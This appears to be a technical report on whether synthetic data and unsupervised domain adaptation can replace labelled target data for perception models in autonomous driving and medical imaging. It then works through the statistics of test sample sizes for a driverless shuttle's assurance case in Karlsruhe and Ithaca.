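Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove that a low error on generated images can't guarantee a low error on real ones if the generator misses part of the real distribution and the class of models is flexible enough. They also constructed an image classifier that was wrong on 0.5 per cent of generated images and 99.25 per cent of real ones. A guarantee is possible if the model's outputs and the right answers change only gradually between similar images, and if most real images lie close to generated ones.

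Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such a classifier. Odunlami and colleagues found that errors on generated and real images rose and fell together across the ordinarily trained models they tested, but they still advise thorough validation on real data.

Showing that a generated test set works requires scoring many models on both generated and real images. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025) did this for visual reasoning puzzles and found correlations above 0.99 between the two sets of scores. The BDD100K experiment used two detectors, which is too few to test for a correlation because any two points lie on a straight line.

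A high correlation between scores on generated and real data isn't enough either, since the generated scores could all be 10 points too high. Suppose a developer scores ten detectors on real and generated snow in one city. The generated scores are 2 points too high on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 3 points across detectors. If an eleventh detector scores 60 on generated snow, its score on real snow should lie between about 51 and 65, with 95 per cent confidence. The developer would need to repeat the comparison for each important class, because the average across classes can match even when the score for pedestrians doesn't.

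This comparison requires labelled snow data from at least one place. Applying its result to a second city assumes that the generator makes the same errors there, which only labelled images from that city can test.

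## Whether adaptation results can replace labelled data from the target

A developer who moves a model to a new city or season needs target labels to train the model and to measure how well it works there. UDA offers a way to train without them, but it doesn't measure the result. Each setting of a UDA method needs its own training run, and accuracy on the target can rise and fall during a run, so the developer has to choose which of hundreds of saved versions of the network to install.

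### Published scores depend on target labels

Researchers needed target labels to calculate every recovery figure in the earlier tables, and they often use the same labels to choose the model. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) examined 49 papers on the topic from leading conferences. Code was available for 35 of them, and 33 of those used target labels to choose the model. Six papers reported using one of three label-free methods, but the code for five of the six also used target labels.

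In *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, Wang and colleagues also note that researchers often tune a method on the same labelled images they use to report its score. Such a score measures how good the best available model is, but a developer without labels may be unable to identify that model.

### Small differences between methods

Musgrave and colleagues tested algorithms from 20 papers on 19 transfers between image collections. One transfer was from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds. The other 18 used the Office31 and OfficeHome datasets, which show everyday objects in different kinds of picture, such as product photos and clip art. For each algorithm and transfer, they tried 100 random settings at each of two network layers and used target labels to choose the best. The table gives average accuracy under this ideal selection.

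| Model | Office31 (%) | OfficeHome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| DANN, an adversarial method from 2016 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| Best of 29 methods and combinations | 88.7 | 69.8 |
| Worst of 29 | 76.2 | 56.2 |

The best method gained about 7 points over the unadapted model, but only 2 to 4 points over DANN. On OfficeHome, 7 of the 29 methods scored lower on average than the unadapted model, even though their settings were chosen using target labels.

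Papers from 2021 reported much larger gains from adaptation than Musgrave and colleagues found. On the OfficeHome transfer with the widest gap, the best methods in those papers beat the unadapted model by 32.5 points on average, while Musgrave and colleagues measured a gap of at most 12.7. They point out that researchers rarely rerun older baselines, so published comparisons may understate how well a well-tuned baseline can perform.

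The best method also depended on the shift. MCC had the highest average on OfficeHome but reached only 63.1 per cent on the digits. STAR reached 95.0 per cent on the digits despite having the lowest average on OfficeHome.

### Choosing a model without labels

Without target labels, a developer has to rank the saved networks by some other score. Researchers call such a score a validator. Common ones include:

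- Source accuracy, which assumes that a network that does well on the source also does well on the target.
- Deep embedded validation (DEV), a form of importance weighting that counts errors on source images more heavily if the images resemble the target.
- Entropy, which favours networks that make confident predictions on the target.
- InfoMax, which favours predictions that are confident for each image but varied across the whole target set.
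- Soft neighbourhood density (SND), which favours networks that give each target image many close neighbours, as happens when images form tight clusters.
- ClassAMI, which groups images by their features and checks whether the groups match the predicted classes.

Musgrave and colleagues tested three of these on 11 transfers, using 1.36 million measurements. They first discarded any network whose source accuracy was below 98 per cent of the unadapted model's. The averages below are calculated from their results for each transfer.

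| Validator | Accuracy of chosen model (%) | Accuracy of best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 68.7 | 82.6 |
| DEV | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| SND | 3.2 | 82.2 |
| SND, with the ranking reversed | 63.8 | 82.2 |

Choosing a network without target labels lost at least 14 points, several times the difference between DANN and the best method. In every transfer, SND chose a network that did no better than guessing. SND gives a high score to a network that maps all images to nearly the same point, because each image then has many close neighbours. The unadapted models averaged 71.5 per cent on these transfers, though on different images, so a developer who chose an adapted model by InfoMax or DEV would probably have done better with an unadapted one. Musgrave and colleagues also needed target labels to set the 98 per cent limit, because they derived it from the most accurate networks.

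A developer who has already chosen one method may lose less. The average loss within a method ranged from 1.2 points for BSP with InfoMax to 57.8 points for SymNets with SND.

Label shift can mislead InfoMax. With H for entropy, the score is

InfoMax = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose 10 per cent of the images from a suburb contain a cyclist. A network that is always right and fully confident scores 0.33. A network that confidently reports a cyclist in half of the images scores 0.69, so a developer choosing by this score would install it, although at least 40 per cent of its answers are wrong.

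### What later work changed

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) obtained better results in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They ranked 35 validator versions on a million saved networks from ten methods and 31 transfers. With the best validator for each method, the average loss ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points across methods.

Adapting models with MCC and choosing among them with ClassAMI gave the highest accuracy. On 12 transfers between clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches, these models averaged 60.9 per cent, compared with 50.3 for the unadapted models. Choosing with target labels would have raised the average only to 61.6, so almost all of the gain was available without them.

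However, Musgrave and colleagues had used target labels from these transfers to find out which validator suited each method. They left only the digits out of that comparison, so the digits are the closest to a new target. On the digits, the method MCC with the validator ClassAMI lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 49.9 per cent, although a network with 69.0 per cent was available. They regard the digits as an outlier because the images and the network differ from the rest. Without labels, a developer entering a new city can't tell whether that city is an outlier too.

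For six of the ten methods, source accuracy was the best validator. On the same 12 transfers, it almost always selected the unadapted network, which avoids any harm from adaptation but also gives up any benefit.

### The whole procedure in medical imaging

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) evaluated adaptation and selection together for medical images in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* Their evidence comes from another field and covers only yes-or-no diagnoses, but the developer faces the same problem. They trained more than 80,000 networks with ten methods, on 11 transfers between hospitals, scanners or groups of patients, and tested 13 validators. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of sick patients and the percentage of healthy patients that a network classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

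Under ideal selection, the best adapted network averaged 84.5 per cent over the 11 transfers, compared with 87.5 per cent for a network trained on target labels. Networks selected using the best validator for each transfer averaged 78.2 per cent, a loss of 6.4 points. The loss on one transfer between chest X-ray datasets was 10.6 points, and it persisted with three other network designs.

A developer would not know which validator suits a transfer and would have to choose one beforehand. The next table shows the results of doing this with each of four validators, averaged over the nine transfers with brain scans and chest X-rays. The unadapted networks also have many saved versions to choose from.

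| Chosen by | Unadapted (%) | Adapted (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 77.1 | 77.0 | −0.1 |
| DEV, normalized | 76.8 | 77.6 | +0.7 |
| InfoMax | 77.8 | 76.8 | −1.0 |
| ClassAMI | 74.3 | 78.8 | +4.5 |
| Target labels | 84.0 | 88.5 | +4.5 |

The real gain from adaptation almost disappeared when three of the four validators were used to choose the networks. The fourth, ClassAMI, preserved the gain, but only relative to the poor unadapted networks that it chose. The gain is 1 point when measured against the best unadapted average in the label-free rows. An unadapted network chosen with target labels scored higher than any adapted network chosen without them.

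The figures for ideal selection are somewhat too high because the same images were used to choose the networks and to score them. A brain-scan test set has only about 100 scans, so part of the top score among more than 1,000 networks is due to luck. The chest X-ray datasets are far larger, so luck explains less of the gap there.

The validators failed in ways a developer could not have predicted. For the versions of one method, ClassAMI's ranking had a correlation of 0.53 with the correct ranking on one transfer and −0.51 on another. Selecting by entropy produced networks that scored exactly 50 per cent on several transfers, as a network does if it gives every patient the same diagnosis, which it can do with complete confidence.

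Xiong and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the networks that the different validators had chosen. This reached 78.0 per cent over all 11 transfers, about as good as knowing which validator was best. But on one chest X-ray transfer it reached only 55.1 per cent, while using labels for 1 per cent of the test images to choose a network gave 77.1 per cent.

### Realistic shifts and fair references

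Benchmarks for unsupervised domain adaptation often use artificial shifts, such as from photographs to sketches. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets whose shifts occur in real use. They tuned each method with labels from places outside both the source and the target, as a developer could.

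Many methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled source data. Methods clearly succeeded only in image classification, on tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions and years. The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They did not improve the detection of wheat heads, the task closest to detecting cars or pedestrians. These results predate the large pretrained networks used in the newer driving studies, so they don't show how well current methods would work.

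The target-trained network used as a reference matters as much as the baseline. In the medical study, the best adapted network beat the target-trained one in 4 of 11 transfers. In one of these 4, the unadapted network also beat it, scoring 92.2 per cent against 81.9. The target dataset in that transfer had only 78 patients with Alzheimer's disease, and Xiong and colleagues had not tuned the target-trained networks extensively. Beating such a reference is weak evidence of what target labels could achieve.

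For object detection, *Align and Distill* (2024) provides a common framework that builds adaptation methods from three losses: one on the labelled source images, one for aligning the two domains and one for the difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions. Researchers can therefore give the unadapted model and the target-trained reference the same network and training settings as the adapted models.

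### The best case for doing without labels

Adaptation is most convincing when the developer knows what causes the drop in performance and can check it. For example, if American cars are longer than German ones, the developer can check the average size of the adapted detector's boxes against sales figures. If a new lidar has fewer beams, the developer can get their angles from its data sheet. Neither check requires labelled scenes. But each covers only one cause, so boxes of the right average length don't show that the detector finds pedestrians.

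Some adapted models have also equalled target-trained ones. Yang and colleagues adapted a detector from Waymo to KITTI with self-training and corrected car sizes, and it scored higher in bird's-eye view than a detector trained on KITTI's labels. This is good evidence that adaptation can replace labels for training in a similar transfer, though the comparison itself required KITTI's labels.

Adaptation can also start sooner than training on labelled target data. A developer could record unlabelled images on the first snowy night and start adapting the model the next day. Labelling 1,000 such images would take 3,300 hours at the 3.3 hours per image that ACDC required, and the snow might be gone before the labels were ready.

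Labelling every place may also be impossible. Sagawa and colleagues note that hundreds of thousands of wildlife cameras are in use, but only a small share have labelled images. A company that enters many cities could instead test its adaptation procedure, including the choice of model, on labelled data from a random sample of them. If the procedure meets the required accuracy in all of 20 sampled cities, then with 95 per cent confidence it would fail in at most 14 per cent of the cities from which the company drew the sample. This result doesn't show that the model works in any particular city outside the sample, or that the procedure works in a country that the sample left out.

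### What a few labels can do

Wang and colleagues argue that unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) usually makes an unrealistic assumption, that no labelled target images are available. Few developers would install a model without checking it on some labelled target images, and they can use some of those images for training.

They tested this by adapting models from computer-generated images to Cityscapes. They set aside 400 labelled Cityscapes images for testing and drew between 1 and 100 others at random, repeating the draw 30 times. They compared using the drawn images only to choose a UDA method's settings with fine-tuning the unadapted model on them. The table gives mIoU for fine-tuning and for IAST, the best of the six UDA methods.

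| Labelled images | Fine-tuning, from GTA5 | IAST, from GTA5 | Fine-tuning, from SYNTHIA | IAST, from SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7 | 49.5 | 30.1 | 45.9 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 50.1 | 42.8 | 49.4 |
| 10 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 46.7 | 50.4 |
| 50 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 58.3 | 50.7 |

Fine-tuning overtook IAST somewhere between 10 and 50 labelled images. Labelling 50 images takes about 75 hours, at one and a half hours each. When Wang and colleagues held back 10 of the 50 images to decide when to stop training, fine-tuning from GTA5 still scored 51.9.

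The comparison favours fine-tuning because the labelled and test images came from the same official set and may show some of the same streets. The UDA methods also date from 2018 to 2020. Newer ones reach nearly 80 mIoU on Cityscapes with stronger networks, and fine-tuning on 50 labels might not beat them.

In the same experiment, choosing settings with a single labelled image gave, on average, at least 95 per cent of the best possible score for each of the six methods, including AdvEnt, the most sensitive to its settings. With five images, the share was at least 97.9 per cent. Medical images needed more labels. A scan provides a single yes or no, while one street image contains many labelled pixels from many classes. Choosing by 5 labelled brain scans, or 1 per cent of the test images in the other transfers, gave an average of 74.8 per cent, below the best validator. With 25 scans or 5 per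 cent, the average was 79.5 per cent, slightly above that validator.

Results from driving also vary with the task. Ten labelled scenes corrected much of the error in car size, and a tenth of the robobus labels closed nearly all of the gap between the two lidar rigs, but 5 per cent of the Singapore data hardly improved a planner trained on Boston data.

Developers can combine labels with adaptation. Wang and colleagues expect, but did not test, that using unlabelled images along with the labelled ones would improve on fine-tuning, though the studies they cite on this combination assume 100 to 500 labelled images. Xiong and colleagues suggest, also without testing it, that choosing which images to label (active learning) might achieve the same gains with fewer labels.

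### Ranking models and estimating their accuracy

A validator that ranked every network correctly would still not show how accurate the best one is. In one transfer between two kinds of eye scan, the best of the adapted networks reached only 65.6 per cent, which made it unfit for use even though a perfect ranking would have put it first.

Some methods estimate accuracy without target labels. DEV is one, but it depends on source images that resemble the target. Another, ATC, relies on the model's confidence, and it usually underestimated the error in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests.

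Adaptation can make a confidence-based estimate of accuracy unreliable. In the earlier auto-rickshaw example, the network's average confidence before self-training is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.71, close to its true accuracy of 70 per cent. If self-training then leads it to label every rickshaw a motorcycle with a confidence of 0.98, the estimated accuracy rises to 98 per cent while the true accuracy falls to zero.

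Under conditional shift, the relationship between images and labels differs between the source and the target. Unlabelled target images don't reveal this difference, so no estimator that uses only those images can account for it. For the same reason, nobody can estimate λ in the classical bound without target labels.

Measuring accuracy takes more labels than improving it. By the formula for independent samples in the first section, 100 labelled images are enough to estimate the share of images that contain an error to within about 14 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Narrowing that to 5 points takes 738 images. These images must also be separate from those used to train or choose the model. The 50 labels used to fine-tune the model that beat IAST therefore could not also have shown that it was good enough.

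### Claims that adaptation results can support

Results from earlier transfers can justify trying one method before another, and expecting some improvement if the new shift has the same cause. Unlabelled recordings from the target can support claims about the model's outputs, for example that its bounding boxes match local car sizes. Labelled results from a random sample of cities can support a claim about how often the whole procedure succeeds in similar cities.

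Adaptation results cannot show that a detector misses at most 2 per cent of pedestrians in a particular city in winter. The developer needs labelled recordings of pedestrians from that city and season, made with the vehicle's own sensors. Adaptation may reduce the number of labels needed to train the detector, but not the number needed to test it.

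## Arguing that the data suffice

A developer with labelled recordings from the target conditions still has to show that they are the right recordings and that there are enough of them. Standards and guidance describe the qualities the data should have, but the developer has to set the numbers.

### What the guidance asks of data

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages, which run from defining the scope of the case to deploying the component. The stage on data in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to consider four properties:

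- Relevance is how closely the data match the conditions of use. One example requires every sample to have sensor positions representative of those on the vehicle.
- Completeness is how well the data cover the measurable conditions in the ODD. For a vehicle that drives at all hours, the example asks for sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting in towns.
- Accuracy mainly concerns labels. If a model must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, the labelling rules have to say which point of the body annotators should mark.
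- Balance is how the samples are distributed. The guidance cites a model for kidney failure whose training data came almost entirely from men (93.6 per cent).

A dataset can be balanced in one respect but not in another. Equal numbers of pedestrians and cyclists are of limited use if all the cyclists appear in summer.

AMLAS permits data from a vehicle similar but not identical to the final one, provided the developer records why the data are still valid. A developer who lowered the cameras by 50 cm would need to give such a justification, and the CamShift results would be evidence against it for most detectors.

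The main specification for AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which is still in its first edition. According to ISO, it applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its chapter on data covers a dataset from requirements and design to validation and maintenance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that this includes a safety analysis to find gaps in the data that could make the vehicle unsafe and propose countermeasures. ISO considers AI too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements to ensure acceptably low risk, so the specification concentrates on principles for each project's own assurance argument.

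*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Qualcomm, proposes making those principles measurable by linking each safety requirement to a quantity that a developer can check. It also treats data collection as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the driving plan that covers the most combinations of conditions in the fewest kilometres.

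UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL (2023) lists the third edition, from March 2023, as current. The standard covers the effects of incomplete or biased training and test data, but not how much risk society should accept. A developer may exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

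### The European Union's AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data. Under Article 10(4), the data must take into account the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), the law presumes that a system complies with Article 10(4) if the provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect this setting.

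The presumption covers only that paragraph, so the provider still has to meet the Act's separate requirements for representative data and accuracy. Neither article specifies how many recordings from a city are enough to reflect it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

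Neither article applies directly to road vehicles. Article 2(2) removes most of the Act's duties for AI in products that certain other EU laws already regulate, including the law on approving motor vehicles. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further vehicle rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 10 but not Article 42, which is in another part of the Act. A vehicle developer therefore can't rely on the presumption, although the content of Article 10(4) may appear in a future vehicle rule.

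### Five claims for a shuttle in two cities

Suppose a developer wants to run a driverless shuttle in Karlsruhe and Ithaca. Each city has a centre and outskirts, which makes four regions. The developer distinguishes three seasons: trees in leaf, bare trees, and snow on the ground. There are also two sensor rigs, because a newer version of the shuttle carries its cameras and lidar in different positions. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 strata, such as the centre of Ithaca in snow with the newer rig.

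The hazard is that the shuttle hits a pedestrian because it failed to detect them. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show how to connect such a hazard to a test score. They write the probability of a crash as a product:

crash probability = exposure to the situation × failure rate of perception × chance that a failure causes a crash

The failure rate depends on weather, light and similar conditions, so they split it further:

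failure rate = Σ (failure rate in condition j) × (share of condition j)

Labelled tests provide the failure rates. Weather records and other statistics provide the share of each condition, which differs between places. Salay and colleagues count only dangerous failures, so missing a pedestrian far from the vehicle might not count.

Assume this calculation permits the shuttle to miss at most 0.1 per cent of the pedestrians who come near its path. The developer then has to support five claims.

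1. The ODD lists the conditions that matter for detecting pedestrians.
2. The training and test data cover each stratum.
3. In each stratum, labelled tests show a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent.
4. For every combination without such a test, the developer either justifies relying on other results or excludes the combination from the ODD.
5. The shuttle recognises when it has left the ODD and then stops safely.

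A developer can draw up the list of conditions by working backwards from the hazard. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They use a fault tree to trace an undetected object back to causes such as fog or a low sun, and give each condition numerical limits. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, for example, and snow when visibility falls below 500 m. The shuttle's developer needs such limits too, because "snow" could mean a dusting or enough to hide the road's lines.

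Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used an algorithm to refine the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) from simulated drives. One of the resulting rules covers rain of more than 1.84 cm per hour at speeds above 57 km/h. It places the car inside the ODD when visibility is at most 2.6 km, but outside when visibility is better. Lower visibility is unlikely to make driving in heavy rain safer, so an engineer should review such rules before the vehicle uses them.

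To support the second claim, the developer can report how many drives, days and places each stratum contains, and whether annotators in both countries followed the same rules. Converted or generated images can fill gaps in the training data. To support the third claim, the developer needs real labelled recordings from each stratum, set aside for testing, because neither theoretical bounds nor adaptation results can establish the miss rate in a stratum.

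### How many pedestrians each stratum needs

The developer should count encounters instead of images. An encounter starts when a pedestrian first becomes visible to the shuttle's sensors and ends at the last moment when braking would still avoid a collision. It counts as a failure if the model has not confirmed a detection by then. Pai counts in a similar way for taxiing aircraft, where the system has 12 images to confirm a No Entry sign. His safety analysis permits 4 failures per 10,000 flights, which he halves to 2 per 10,000 signs because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average.

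If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 72,000 across 24 strata. At 30 suitable encounters a day, one stratum would take 100 days, longer than snow stays on the ground in many winters. Pai's target of 2 in 10,000 would require about 15,000 signs.

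Salay and colleagues instead calculate the upper bound by adding a multiple of √(m(1 − m)/N) to m, the miss rate measured in N samples. They consider this formula usable above 30 samples, but it gives a bound of zero whenever the test finds no misses. The exact bound after 100 encounters without a miss is 3 per cent.

With 24 separate tests, some strata may pass by luck. If the true miss rate were just above 0.1 per cent everywhere, there would be a 71 per cent chance of at least one stratum passing. To have 95 per cent confidence that all 24 bounds hold, the developer can divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by 24. Each stratum then needs ln(24/0.05)/0.001, or about 6,200 encounters, and the total rises to about 148,000.

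The developer needs this stricter test if the shuttle will run in whichever strata pass. If it starts running only when all 24 strata pass without a miss, 3,000 encounters per stratum are enough, because a stratum with a miss rate above the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing and a single failure stops the launch. But few models would pass, because a model needs a true miss rate of about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the limit, to have an even chance of no misses in 72,000 encounters.

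A practical test plan must therefore allow some misses. The table shows how many encounters one stratum needs to keep the 95 per cent bound at 0.1 per cent, and how often a model with half the permitted miss rate would pass.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing at a true miss rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 4 | 9,160 | 52% |
| 12 | 19,450 | 82% |

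The developer has to choose the row before the test, because adding encounters after each miss until the bound is acceptable would make the stated confidence false.

### Encounters that are not independent

Encounters on the same drive share the same light, weather and dirt on the lens, so the shuttle is more likely to miss a second pedestrian if it has already missed one. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of encounters by

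1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of encounters in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If r is 0, the results are unrelated. If r is 1, every result in a group is the same and the group counts as one encounter.

Suppose the developer records 3,000 encounters on 150 drives, with 20 on each drive and r = 0.1. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. With no misses, the bound is 0.29 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if all 3,000 were independent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 8,700 encounters if the developer adds drives of the same length. If the developer instead makes the 150 drives longer, with 58 encounters on each, the factor rises to 6.7 and the 8,700 encounters are equivalent to only about 1,300 independent ones.

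Images from one encounter are even more alike. With 30 images of each pedestrian and r = 0.9, the factor is 27.1, so 90,000 images of 3,000 pedestrians provide about as much statistical evidence as 3,300 independent images. Labelling all 30 images of each pedestrian therefore adds little statistical evidence beyond labelling one.

How strongly failures are correlated across images depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues give the example of a system that places an oncoming car in the wrong position. If rain or snow causes the error, it may occur independently in each image, but if the car's reflective surface causes it, the error recurs in every image.

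A test without misses can't show how strongly misses are correlated. The developer could estimate r from a more common error, such as losing a pedestrian for a single image, and assume that complete misses cluster to the same degree. The formula is also only approximate when misses are rare.

A shuttle's fixed route creates further groups of related encounters. The shuttle passes the same stops every day, often with the same commuters waiting, so 3,000 encounters may involve only a few hundred people and a dozen backgrounds. All the encounters in snow may also come from a single winter.

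### Ways to need fewer encounters

The developer could test 125 pedestrians in each stratum and pool the 3,000 results. If the model misses none of them, the upper bound on the average miss rate is 0.1 per cent. This bound applies to each stratum only if the miss rate is the same in all of them. Otherwise, one stratum could have a miss rate of 2.4 per cent and the other 23 a rate of zero, and the average would still be 0.1 per cent.

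Data from different seasons shouldn't be pooled if the miss rates differ, but misses are too rare to compare across such small samples. The developer should instead compare something that can be measured in every encounter, such as the distance at which the detector first finds the pedestrian. If that is 40 m in summer and 25 m in snow, the seasons need separate tests. Earlier results give little reason to expect equal miss rates, since YOLO11m missed many more people at night.

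Another possible assumption is that the effects of region, season and rig add up. A new rig would then raise the miss rate by the same amount in every region and season. The developer would need to test one starting stratum and six others that each differ from it in one respect (three in region, two in season and one in rig). This takes 7 × 3,000 = 21,000 encounters instead of 72,000. The miss rate in an untested stratum would be at most the sum of the rates in three tested ones. If none of the three has a miss in n encounters each, the bound of 3/n also applies to the sum of their rates.

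This calculation adds the effects, so it gives too low a figure if they multiply. Suppose the starting stratum has a miss rate of 0.02 per cent, and snow and the new rig each triple it. Adding the two increases predicts a miss rate of 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10 per cent for the new rig in snow, but multiplying gives 0.18 per cent. Testing the new rig in snow could show whether the effects add or multiply, again using a frequent measurement such as detection distance. The satellite images in *WILDS* show that effects do not always add.

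The developer could also borrow evidence from other cities where the shuttle already runs. Suppose their average miss rate is 0.05 per cent, and the rate varies between cities with a standard deviation s of 0.02 percentage points. A common method combines this average with the local result and gives the local result a weight of

n / (n + v/s²)

where n is the number of local encounters and v is the variance of a single result, here about 0.0005. The ratio v/s² is 12,500, so the other cities count as much as 12,500 local encounters.

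Borrowing results from other cities saves much testing if the new city resembles them, but it can hide a difference between them. Suppose the shuttle misses 4 of 1,000 pedestrians in Ithaca, or 0.4 per cent. The local result has a weight of only 7 per cent, so the combined estimate is 0.076 per cent, which is below the limit. Yet in a city with the average miss rate, only about one such test in 570 would produce four or more misses. The developer should treat this as evidence that Ithaca is different and stop borrowing results from the other cities.

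Narrowing the ODD removes strata altogether. Snow is rare in Karlsruhe, so the developer may never collect the 3,000 encounters needed for each snow stratum. Excluding snow removes four strata and the need to collect 12,000 encounters, but the developer still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast. In an example from UL, the vehicle responds to such snow by ending its trip and stopping in its lane, and the developer argues from evidence that snow is infrequent enough for the added risk from these stops to be acceptable. That argument would be much harder to make in Ithaca, where snow is common.

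The exclusion assumes that the shuttle detects the snow. If unexpected snow affects 5 trips in 10,000 and the shuttle fails to detect it on 1 in 20 of those, it keeps driving through snow on 2.5 trips in 100,000. Weather records and tests of the shuttle's snow detection would show whether either figure is too low.

The developer might instead set a looser limit for a rare condition. Salay and colleagues divide the total permitted risk among hazards, and the same idea works for conditions. If snow accounts for 0.5 per cent of encounters in Karlsruhe, a limit of 2 per cent in snow adds only 0.01 percentage points to the city's average miss rate and needs only 150 encounters. In a winter when snow's share rises to 5 per cent, the same limit adds 0.1 points, as much as the whole permitted rate. The limit also exposes anyone who meets the shuttle in snow to as much as 20 times the miss rate allowed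 in other conditions, which a regulator may not accept.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions while driving

The fifth claim depends on out-of-distribution detection, which is software that detects when the shuttle has left the conditions it was tested in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic sign detector for Europe to show what such software has to handle. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few images of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data, for instance because the developer chose the training settings that gave the highest overall score.

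Most detection methods measure how similar a new input is to known data and raise an alarm when the similarity falls below a threshold. Christensen and colleagues do this with measured conditions such as weather and speed instead of images. Each recorded combination of conditions has an affinity α to the current one, which is 1 for an identical combination and approaches 0 as the difference grows. The software combines the affinities:

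total affinity = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

Two records with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The developer sets the threshold using permitted conditions that the software has not yet used, and decides what share of them the software may wrongly reject. This approach could recognise rain at −1 °C as unfamiliar even if the ODD permits both rain and frost, because the recordings may never show them together.

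Christensen and colleagues leave out neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs. Such a network would need its own training data, assurance and ODD.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose an image-based detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and 1 per cent of familiar ones, and 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct. At 10 images per second, it raises a false alarm about every 10 seconds. The shuttle would have to wait for several alarms in a row before stopping, which would delay its response to correct alarms.

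An out-of-distribution detector misses some failures. It doesn't flag a road sign that the model failed to learn, because similar images are in the training data. It also compares only inputs, so it can't detect a conditional shift, such as white lines meaning different things in Karlsruhe and Ithaca.

The developer also needs evidence that the detector works. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it recognises at least 95 per cent of snowfalls requires 59 independent snowfalls without a failure, which could take several winters. The developer also has no test set for conditions that nobody has thought of.

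The developer can multiply the failure rates of the detector and the perception model only if the two fail independently. If the model misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in unexpected snow and the detector fails to recognise 5 per cent of such snow, the product is 0.1 per cent. But if ice on the lens makes both fail at once, the combined failure rate could be as high as 2 per cent. Runtime detection therefore supports the argument for excluding a condition, but it can't replace tests of the conditions in which the shuttle is meant to drive.

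### Conditions missing from the list

All of these claims depend on the list of conditions, and critics can object that no such list is complete. Paterson and colleagues accept that nobody can provide a complete set of possible inputs for a camera on the open road. If the developer overlooks the carnival costumes that people in Karlsruhe wear in February, the model could pass its tests in all 24 strata and the shuttle could still fail to recognise a child dressed as a bear.

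One reply is to search for conditions systematically. Salay and colleagues recommend CV-HAZOP, in which engineers use a set of guide words to ask what could disturb each step of a vision system. UL says its own lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. Such searches make the list longer but don't show that it is complete.

Salay and colleagues therefore include a separate claim for whatever the list omits. For driving situations, they cite a catalogue from the US road safety agency NHTSA that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, and suggest estimating the remaining risk from the other 0.6 per cent. They acknowledge that this assumes crashes caused by people are a guide to crashes caused by automated systems. That assumption is doubtful for perception, since a human driver would recognise a child in a bear costume and a perception model might not.

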